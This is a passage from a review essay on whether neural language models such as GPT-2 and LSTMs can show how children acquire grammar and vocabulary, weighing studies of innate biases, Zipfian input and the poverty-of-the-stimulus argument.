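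GPT-2 learned to put a marker four words after the verb, although less well than it learned the natural rule. This may be a real difference between people and models, but the comparison includes only four students, who saw lists of example sentences, whereas GPT-2 saw 100 million words. Linguistics students may also be unusually inclined to look for phrases, and Smith and colleagues suggest that people with less training might have been readier to try counting. The result may also depend on whether people have to discover the rule or are taught it, since anyone told to count to three can do so.

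Christopher's results are hard to interpret. He learned an agreement pattern that was supposed to be impossible, and three of the four students didn't. Smith and colleagues attribute this to his exceptional feel for word endings. They also point out that negation comes early in the clause in Greek, which he had been studying, whereas none of his languages moves the object to the front in the past tense. His success with a rule may therefore have depended partly on how familiar it looked.

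*On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* (Bates, 1997) reviews Smith and Tsimpli's later book about Christopher. Bates found Christopher fascinating but was not convinced that he was a true savant, which weakens the case for treating his language ability as separate from the rest of his mind.

### Regular and irregular invented languages

People and networks are more clearly alike in how they respond to regularity. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2023) used ten small languages that groups of volunteers had created in an earlier experiment. Each language had 23 labels for scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. A regular language might label one shape moving in two directions "fest-ii" and "fest-ui", with one part for the shape and another for the direction, while an irregular language might use "kuim" and "goom".

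The researchers compared three kinds of learner:

- 100 adults, ten per language, who had practised with feedback in an earlier study
- 1,000 LSTMs trained from random weights, 100 per language
- GPT-3.5, a large transformer already trained on web text, which received the 23 labels in its prompt

All three kinds of learner then had to label new scenes. Galke and colleagues measured how systematic the new labels were by checking whether similar scenes got similar labels. All three produced more systematic labels when the language was more regular. The LSTMs also learned regular languages faster, though with enough training they could memorise any of the ten languages almost perfectly.

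The networks' labels were more similar to people's in regular languages than in irregular ones. For one new scene in the most regular kind of language, a person and GPT-3.5 both wrote "nif-k", while an LSTM wrote "nif-kks". In the least regular kind, their answers for one scene were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe". Any learner that can use a pattern will give similar answers when the language has an obvious one. An inductive bias should be most visible when the examples leave several options open, and in those cases the networks didn't resemble people much, though people didn't agree with each other much either.

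These results provide little evidence about transformers as artificial learners, since the only transformer in the experiment had already been trained on English and many other languages. The adults also had prior knowledge of language. Galke and colleagues predict that children will also benefit from regularity, and they planned a separate study to test this.

### Skewed word frequencies

The best human evidence from very young learners concerns Zipfian word frequencies. Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon (2022), in *The learnability consequences of Zipfian distributions in language*, measured how predictable words are from their frequencies alone. The measure is entropy,

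H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the text made up by word w. Four equally common words have an entropy of 2 bits. If their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, so a listener can guess the next word a little more easily. Speech to children turned out to have similar entropy in 15 languages.

Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon played continuous streams of invented words to Hebrew-speaking children and adults, who had to work out where each word began and ended. Both groups did best when the words were about as predictable as in real languages. In an earlier version of the work (2020), they reported that less skewed word frequencies helped less, and that making the words even more predictable did not help further.

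People old enough for that task have heard skewed frequencies all their lives, so they may just be used to them. Wolters, Ota and Arnon (2025), in *Skewed distributions facilitate infants' word segmentation*, therefore tested infants aged seven to nine months. The infants heard a stream of four invented words with either equal or skewed frequencies. Those who heard the skewed stream later showed a larger difference in looking times between familiar and unfamiliar words, which suggests that they had picked out the words better. Long experience with language is a much less likely explanation at that age.

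Skewed frequencies seem to help with other tasks too. In *Zipfian distributions facilitate children's learning of novel word-referent mappings*, Wolters, Lavi-Rotbain and Arnon (2024) found that they help children learn what new words refer to. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024) reviews similar results for visual patterns and grammatical categories, but notes that such studies are relatively few. It also cites an experiment in which people passed a story from one to the next, and the frequencies of made-up nouns, equal at first, became skewed.

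This resembles Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's finding that networks learned English better after training on an artificial language with Zipfian frequencies, but the two experiments test different things. The infants and adults heard skewed frequencies in the language they were learning, while the networks were trained on them in one language and tested on another with a new vocabulary. The networks also received text already divided into tokens, so they never had to find the words in a stream of sound. A closer test would first teach people an invented language with either skewed or uniform frequencies, then measure how well they learn a second language that is the same for everybody.

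### The order in which children and models learn grammar

A model with the same biases as children and similar input should have difficulty with the same things. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested this by training 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, each with a different random seed. Every 100 steps, they gave the models 96 minimal-pair tests of grammar and meaning. The human data came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and six years old. Researchers had recorded about 150 utterances from each child at home and counted a structure as learned if it occurred in the recording.

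Only three structures in children's speech matched the models' tests closely enough to compare. Children produce simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses. Of the 48 models, 46 reached 55 per cent accuracy on subject–verb agreement in simple sentences first, then in questions, then across relative clauses.

Evanson and colleagues calculate a chance of about 1 in 10³⁶ that the models would learn the three structures in the same order as children by coincidence. That figure reflects how closely the models agree with each other. Because they all shared an architecture and training text, they provide only one order to compare with the children's. Three structures can be ordered in six ways, so a model with nothing in common with children would match them one time in six.

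The order also depends on how the researchers define learning. When they counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned, and a test of long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues point out that a model can reach this threshold early by chance on tests where its final score is low.

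The models had not mastered relative clauses either. They did no better than chance when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, so they were probably relying on the nearest noun. That is a different ability from the one a child shows by saying "the boy that I saw sang."

The study found that the models learned in parallel. They began to improve within the first 300 steps on 95 per cent of the tests they could eventually pass, though at different speeds. The recordings of the children only show whether a structure occurs, so they can't show whether children also learn in parallel.

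### The order in which they learn words

Vocabulary allows a much larger comparison. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compares when children and models acquire 611 words, taken from a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. For children, the age of acquisition is the age at which half of them say the word. For models, it is the training step at which the word's surprisal has fallen halfway from that of random guessing to the lowest the model reaches.

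For "Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models" (2022), Chang and Bergen trained GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that fills in masked words), and two LSTMs, one that reads only from left to right and one that uses the words on both sides. They then looked for properties that predict when a learner acquires a word, controlling for the other properties.

| Property of the word | Models | Children |
|---|---|---|
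| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Later (no effect in the left-to-right LSTM) | Later |
| Has more letters | Earlier | Later |
| Refers to something concrete | No effect | Earlier |
| Is a noun, not a verb or adjective | Later in left-to-right models, no effect in the others | Earlier |

Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned words, but only about 1 per cent in children. Words like "the" are extremely common, but children start saying them late. Chang and Bergen conclude that children's preference for concrete words can't come from how those words are distributed in text, and attribute it to what children see, touch and do.

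That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison also mixes differences between the learners with differences in their input. The models were trained on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia, in sentences averaging 15 tokens. The researchers took the children's word frequencies from transcripts of speech to children, where sentences average 4.5 tokens. Saying a word also differs from predicting it, and short words are easier to say. *Baby Scale* (2026) brings the input closer to a child's by training models on the language recorded in individual families. It then relates how well the models predict the words on the same checklist to the ages at which children acquire those words.

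### The biases that researchers have built into models

People and models both do better with regular languages, and both tend to learn frequent words early. Almost any learner that generalises from examples would do the same, so these similarities don't help to decide between the biases that researchers have given to models, such as a readiness for crossing links, attention guided by phrases, or a memory that grows.

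None of the experiments above compares how easily people learn nested and crossing links. The Max Planck Institute's overview mentions studies in which Broca's area was involved when people processed hierarchical dependencies in artificial grammars, but a learner could process those dependencies there and still find crossing links just as easy to learn.

An experiment on adults would have trouble settling the question because, as Kallini and Potts point out, it can't avoid the influence of the participants' own languages. English speakers have heard nested clauses all their lives, so if they learned nested patterns faster, the advantage might come from knowing English.

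Researchers could still reduce the influence of experience by comparing speakers of different languages. Swiss German speakers regularly use crossing links, which English speakers rarely encounter. If both groups learned nested patterns faster than crossing ones of the same length, their own grammar would be a less likely explanation. If only the English speakers did, the preference would probably be learned.

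## What results from machines can and cannot show about people

There are few experiments on people, so most claims about how children learn are inferences from what a model did. Such claims can mean that a bias is necessary, sufficient or useful. A bias is necessary if no learner could acquire the grammar without it. It is sufficient if adding it to a learner's other abilities is enough to acquire the grammar from what children hear. It is useful if it makes learning faster or more reliable. A bias could be useful, or even sufficient, without children having it.

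### What a success shows

Warstadt and Bowman work out when a result from a model also applies to people. They call anything that helps a learner an "advantage", whether it is an innate bias or something in the input. Researchers test whether an advantage is necessary by removing it and checking whether the model still learns.

One of their examples is the sentence "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has a clause inside a clause inside a clause. Researchers could delete every sentence of this kind from the training text and test whether the model still prefers "lives" to "live". If it does, at least one learner can do without such sentences. To conclude that children could do without a bias too, researchers need three premises:

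1. The model lacks the bias.
2. The model has no advantage over a child in its input.
3. What the model has learned is what people know.

If all three hold, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for that construction, because a learner without the bias has acquired the construction from input no richer than a child's. Children might still have the bias. Warstadt and Bowman point out that learnable knowledge can also be innate, since an individual born with it has an advantage over one who has to acquire it.

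No experiment described so far clearly satisfies all three premises. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers learned the hierarchical question rule without decisive questions, but their artificial training text had many sentences where one clause interrupts another, so the second premise fails. The third is also doubtful because researchers usually score only the first word of the question.

### Does the model lack the bias?

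Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, objects to the first premise. Researchers often treat networks as blank slates, he argues, although every modern architecture has strong preferences of its own. His best illustration is an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four examples:

| Input | Output |
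|---|---|
| aabaa | b |
| bbabb | a |
| aaaaa | a |
| bbbbb | b |

A model could output the middle letter, which Baroni calls the hierarchical rule, or the third letter, which he calls the linear rule. The string aaabaaa distinguishes the two rules because its middle letter is b and its third is a. Transformers and LSTMs with attention were strongly biased toward the middle letter. LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows, were strongly biased toward the third.

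Warstadt and Bowman agree that every learner has biases, and reply that a model doesn't have to be a blank slate. Nobody claims that children are. To show that a bias specific to language is unnecessary, the model only has to lack that bias and have general biases no stronger than a child's. They define a learner's innate advantage as the probability that it ends up with an acceptable grammar:

A(L, H*) = Σ P(e), over all environments e for which L(e) is in H*.

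Here L(e) is the generalisation that learner L reaches in environment e, and H* is the set of generalisations a native speaker might have. Suppose there are only two environments, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner reaches a generalisation in H* only in the first. The learner's innate advantage is then 0.7.

The definition is clear, but nobody can use it to compare a model with a child, because researchers would have to train the model repeatedly in different environments and know what children would learn in environments no child has experienced. Warstadt and Bowman admit that if researchers knew this about children, they would have much less need for models.

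The definition does make clear that an advantage is always relative to a target. Transformers preferred the middle letter in Kharitonov and Chaabouni's task, but they moved the first auxiliary when Petty and Frank tested them on questions. A preference in one task is therefore poor evidence about another, and researchers who say that a model lacks a bias need to test it on something close to the construction they care about.

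Baroni would rather treat networks as linguistic theories. On this view, an untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and training it on one language produces a grammar of that language. But researchers who adopt a theory should be able to say why they chose it. Baroni reviewed the relevant papers at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language networks. In 2018, 12 of the 13 papers studied LSTMs. By 2020, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Researchers had switched because transformers worked better in applications.

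The choice of architecture matters less for claims that a bias is necessary, because a single learner of any design that succeeds without that bias is a counterexample. It matters a great deal for claims about how people learn, because the architecture is part of the claim.

### Has the model learned what people know?

The third premise is the target of Lan and colleagues in the 2024 version of their article. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy had concluded that networks learn how question words link to gaps, the places where a phrase is missing, and that they also learn the island constraints on those links. Lan and colleagues tested some slightly harder sentences:

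| | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon |
| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon | I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon |

In the first row, "who" stands for the person John is talking to, and the gap where that person would normally be named is inside the subject of "is going to annoy". English normally doesn't allow a gap there, but a second gap after "annoy" makes the sentence acceptable. In the second row, a gap in one half of the "and" phrase requires a gap in the other half.

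The researchers tested seven models. The smallest training text was 8.6 million tokens of speech to children, which they equate with ten months of a child's experience, and the largest was 402 billion tokens, or more than 36,000 years. All seven preferred the ungrammatical version of both examples. Over thousands of similar sentences, GPT-3 did best but was right only 40.9 per cent of the time on parasitic gaps and 71.6 per cent on across-the-board movement.

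Some of these errors may not concern gaps. A model assigns probabilities, and Lan and colleagues stress that an improbable sentence can still be grammatical. "Annoy" usually has an object right after it, so a model could favour "annoy you" simply because that pattern is common. The researchers therefore also tested whether a model assigns a gap a higher probability after "who" than after "that" in a matching sentence. In the 2022 draft, GPT-3 passed this easier test on about 98 per cent of the parasitic-gap items, and three other models passed on 69 to 88 per cent.

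Lan and colleagues take the remaining errors as evidence that the models lack adequate knowledge, since many involve simple sentences with common words. The models may instead have learned the link, but other learned patterns override it. The choice between these descriptions hardly matters for the third premise. People reliably accept the grammatical sentences and these models don't reliably prefer them, so the models' success on simpler sentences doesn't show that they have acquired the human rule.

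### What a failure shows

When one model fails, another might still succeed. To infer from a failure that people need a bias the model lacked, researchers would have to show that the model had every other advantage a child has. Warstadt and Bowman therefore recommend looking for successes in models with fewer advantages than children, because it is far easier to reduce a model's training text than to give it a child's experiences.

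Lan and colleagues use models' failure on parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement to judge whether the training text was rich enough to learn from. They treat the models as proxies for a good general-purpose learner, which doesn't exist yet, without assuming that the models resemble people. The models might have failed because they were poor learners rather than because the text was poor, so Lan and colleagues retrained an LSTM on Wikipedia text with several thousand extra sentences containing these constructions. In the draft, its score on the easier test rose from 77 to 100 per cent for parasitic gaps and from 88 to 98 per cent for across-the-board movement. Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the original text was too poor.

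This is better evidence than a bare failure, but it has two weaknesses. First, the extra sentences came from the same templates as the test sentences, with different combinations of words, so the network may have learned the templates. Second, whether a text is too poor to learn from depends on the learner. A network that needs thousands of examples will fail on a text with fifty, even if fifty would be enough for a better general-purpose learner. *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a response from a reading group, is sympathetic to the goal but reports that results from models that serve only as proxies are difficult to interpret.

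### What a helpful bias shows

Researchers can also add a bias and see whether it helps. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* treats this test as equally important, because linguists often propose an innate constraint without checking whether it would make learning easier. If a constraint doesn't help any learner, there is less reason to propose it.

If a bias helps a model learn language, that is weak evidence that people have the same bias. A network that started with an English dictionary would learn English faster, but babies are not born with one. No experiment has shown that a bias is sufficient for human-like language acquisition, either. Showing this would require a model that learns what children learn from what children hear, and the biases that Yang and colleagues added to their models did not achieve this.

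The advantage that Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found for crossing brackets over nested ones shows how much has to be ruled out. Before it can suggest anything about children, researchers have to exclude at least these explanations:

- **Chance.** Later experiments gave unstable results, and some reversed the ranking.
- **Starting weights.** One artificial language may leave the weights in a better range for further training, whatever its structure.
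- **Architecture.** Transformers are good at counting, which is enough for crossing brackets but not for nested ones.
- **Timing.** In the nested language, an open pair is no more likely to close after five steps than after one. In the crossing language, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky made some distances likelier than others, so the network could learn to keep track of distance. That skill may help with English even if crossing doesn't.
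- **Retrieval.** The network may have become better at finding earlier tokens, which helps with any text.
- **Overlap with the text.** Transformers may learn nesting quickly from English anyway.
- **Subject matter.** Practice with crossing links may mainly help with encyclopedia articles.

The timing explanation would be fairly easy to test with a crossing language in which every open pair is equally likely to close next, and a nested language with the same link lengths.

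Even if researchers excluded all seven, the result would only show what helps a transformer. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky say their findings are compatible with human biases that are innate, that come from other parts of cognition or communication, or that children learn from earlier experience, so the experiment can't decide between nativists and their opponents.

### Which way the differences cut

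Models and children differ in many ways besides the bias under study. If a difference favours the model, the model's successes are weaker evidence about children and its failures are stronger evidence. The reverse is true if the difference favours the child.

| Difference | Who is better off |
|---|---|
| Models often get more text than a child hears | Model |
| Models go through the same text several times | Probably the model |
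| Text comes divided into words and sentences | Mostly the model |
| Written sentences are longer and more complex | Depends on the construction |
| Text has no pitch, rhythm or pauses | Child |
| Models have nothing to see or touch | Child |
| Models have nobody to talk to | Child |

When a model trains on the same text more than once, the number of words in its corpus understates its exposure to language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's networks trained on 103 million tokens of English twice and 63 million tokens of Basque four times. A child hears most sentences once, though memory may replay some.

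A model trained on written text also doesn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and punctuation shows it where many phrases begin and end. Warstadt and Bowman reported in 2022 that the best models trained on audio scored only 58 per cent on a spoken version of BLiMP, compared with over 79 per cent for models trained on 100 million words of text. But tokenizers can put a model at a disadvantage by cutting words into meaningless pieces. Text also lacks the melody of speech, which probably helps children find phrases, though punctuation partly makes up for this.

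It is harder to judge how much a learner's surroundings matter. Seeing what people are talking about should help a child learn language, but it can't be necessary, because blind children acquire language too, as Yang and colleagues note. As of 2022, Warstadt and Bowman had found hardly any evidence that adding images improved a model's grammar. They suspect this was partly because most of the models had learned from picture captions, which are very different from conversation. When researchers had models learn by communicating with each other, the models' messages drifted away from any human language.

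Drawing conclusions about people from models assumes that researchers know which differences between the two are advantages for the model. Warstadt and Bowman count a large working memory as one of these advantages. Under Newport's less-is-more hypothesis, it would be a handicap, and transformers with a limited but growing memory did learn syntax better. A researcher who removes a supposed advantage may therefore be helping the model. Researchers can find out only by varying each difference separately.

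Perplexity is too coarse to show which constructions a model has learned, so an experiment that measures only perplexity can't satisfy the third premise, whether the model or the human learner has the advantage.

### From shared behaviour to shared mechanism

Warstadt and Bowman write that the more alike two systems behave, the stronger the evidence that they share a mechanism. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin objected to this kind of reasoning in 2023, using formal logic to show where arguments from networks to brains go wrong. Even if a certain mechanism would make people behave as they do, it doesn't follow that people use it, because a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

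The objection is logically correct, but similar behaviour can still be evidence of a shared mechanism. Its strength depends on how likely the behaviour would be without the mechanism. If 90 per cent of learners with the mechanism behaved this way and so did 80 per cent of learners without it, observing the behaviour would multiply the odds in favour of the mechanism by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If only 10 per cent of learners without it did, observing the behaviour would multiply the odds by nine. By this measure, the tendency of both models and children to learn frequent words early is almost no evidence that they share a mechanism.

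Baroni describes a much more telling case from work he did with Yair Lakretz and others. They examined an LSTM unit by unit and found that a very small circuit stored whether a subject was singular or plural, and could do this for only one subject at a time. This led to an odd prediction about sentences like "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired". Because the circuit is already storing the number of "kid", the network should get "is" right but make mistakes on "like", even though "dogs" and "like" are closer together than "kid" and "is". The researchers found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people.

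People may make these mistakes for another reason, and the weaker effect makes the result less certain. But few would have expected the shorter link to be harder, so the experiment could easily have contradicted the model. It took about four years, and by the end many engineers considered the LSTM obsolete.

The dispute over what models can show about people is often about levels of explanation. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry them out. Futrell and Mahowald report objections from Philip Resnik and from Nair and Phillips, who argue that a match between models and people at the computational level doesn't establish a match at the other two. Nair and Phillips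 accept that models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is to process, but they consider that a different project from finding out what the mind computes at each word.

Resnik imagines aliens who learned to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and sees no reason why their brains should work like ours. He also points out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could probe. They also expect more convergence than Resnik does, because artificial networks trained on images resemble the visual system in some respects.

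A transformer that acquires a construction without built-in grammar can refute a claim that such grammar is necessary, even if it doesn't learn the way people do. Similarly, a dolphin scientist who discovered sharks would learn that catching prey doesn't require echoes, but would learn little about how dolphins process them. A transformer's attention heads aren't evidence about a child's brain until someone tests a prediction in people.

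### Data efficiency and soft biases

In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (*Psychological Review*, 2025), Bowers argues that researchers have been too quick to use neural networks as evidence against innate knowledge of language. Some networks learn syntax from about as much language as a child hears in a few years, but Bowers replies that the training conditions and learning resources of networks and children are poorly matched. Bowers and Mitchell add that language models generally need many orders of magnitude more language input than infants, and conclude that the models lack innate biases that people have.

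The first point is a fair challenge to the second premise, but differences between models and children also weaken conclusions drawn from models' failures. If children learn from less language than models do because they have voices, faces and things to look at, the gap doesn't show that they have innate grammar. The gap shows that children have something ordinary models lack, but it doesn't identify what that is.

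Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, accept that the gap is real and that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument still holds because of it. They deny that there is evidence for built-in grammar as the main thing missing. Researchers have built linguistic structure into networks in many ways, which has made learning somewhat more efficient but has not come close to closing the gap. Futrell and Mahowald expect more powerful general learning methods to do better, but that is a forecast, and the failure of the structures tried so far doesn't rule out others.

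A broader argument concerns the kind of bias that linguists should look for. Generative linguists have often reasoned that a learner must have a restricted set of possible grammars, or it would fit its data with some useless generalisation. The restrictions would then also explain why languages resemble each other. Modern neural networks undermine the first step of this reasoning because they can represent an enormous range of patterns, including useless ones that fit the training data perfectly, yet often generalise well because training favours simpler solutions. A learner can therefore avoid useless generalisations by preferring some solutions over others, even if its set of possible grammars is not restricted.

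Futrell and Mahowald concede that children may still have hard limits, and that a soft bias could be innate and specific to language. They conclude that hard limits are now one hypothesis among several, which seems right and is more modest than either side's rhetoric would suggest. They don't want language models to replace linguistic theory. They compare them to the model systems of other sciences, which researchers study because they can intervene on them, and they use linguists' concepts to describe what they find. A model used this way doesn't need every human limit, so they don't think that learning an impossible language disqualifies it.

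### A standard that both sides could accept

Critics and defenders disagree about what models have shown so far, but much less about what would count as showing it. Kallini and Potts ask for linking hypotheses, explicit statements of which part of a model corresponds to what in people, and judge a model by how informative those statements are. Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, could hardly object to that. Combined with Warstadt and Bowman's premises, it gives a workable set of requirements:

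- Say whether the claim is that a bias is necessary, sufficient, useful or present in people, and at which of Marr's levels.
- Test whether the model has the bias, using a task close to the construction at issue.
- List the other differences between the model and a child, and say which way each one cuts.
- Test the construction itself, including its harder cases, and show that a model that only counts short word sequences fails.
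- Repeat the whole experiment with different seeds. Futrell and Mahowald put the electricity for training a small model at home at about 36 cents, so cost is rarely an excuse.
- For any claim about what people have, derive a prediction that would be surprising if the claim were false, and test it on people.

A claim about the biases children actually have must meet the last requirement. A claim that a bias is unnecessary doesn't have to, because it needs only one suitable learner that succeeds without that bias.

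Researchers could test Kallini and Potts's proposal about limited memory in people. If a model's memory corresponds to a person's, people with shorter memory spans should have more trouble with an invented language that separates related words, even after researchers control for general ability. If they don't, that correspondence is in doubt, however well the model with less memory distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones.
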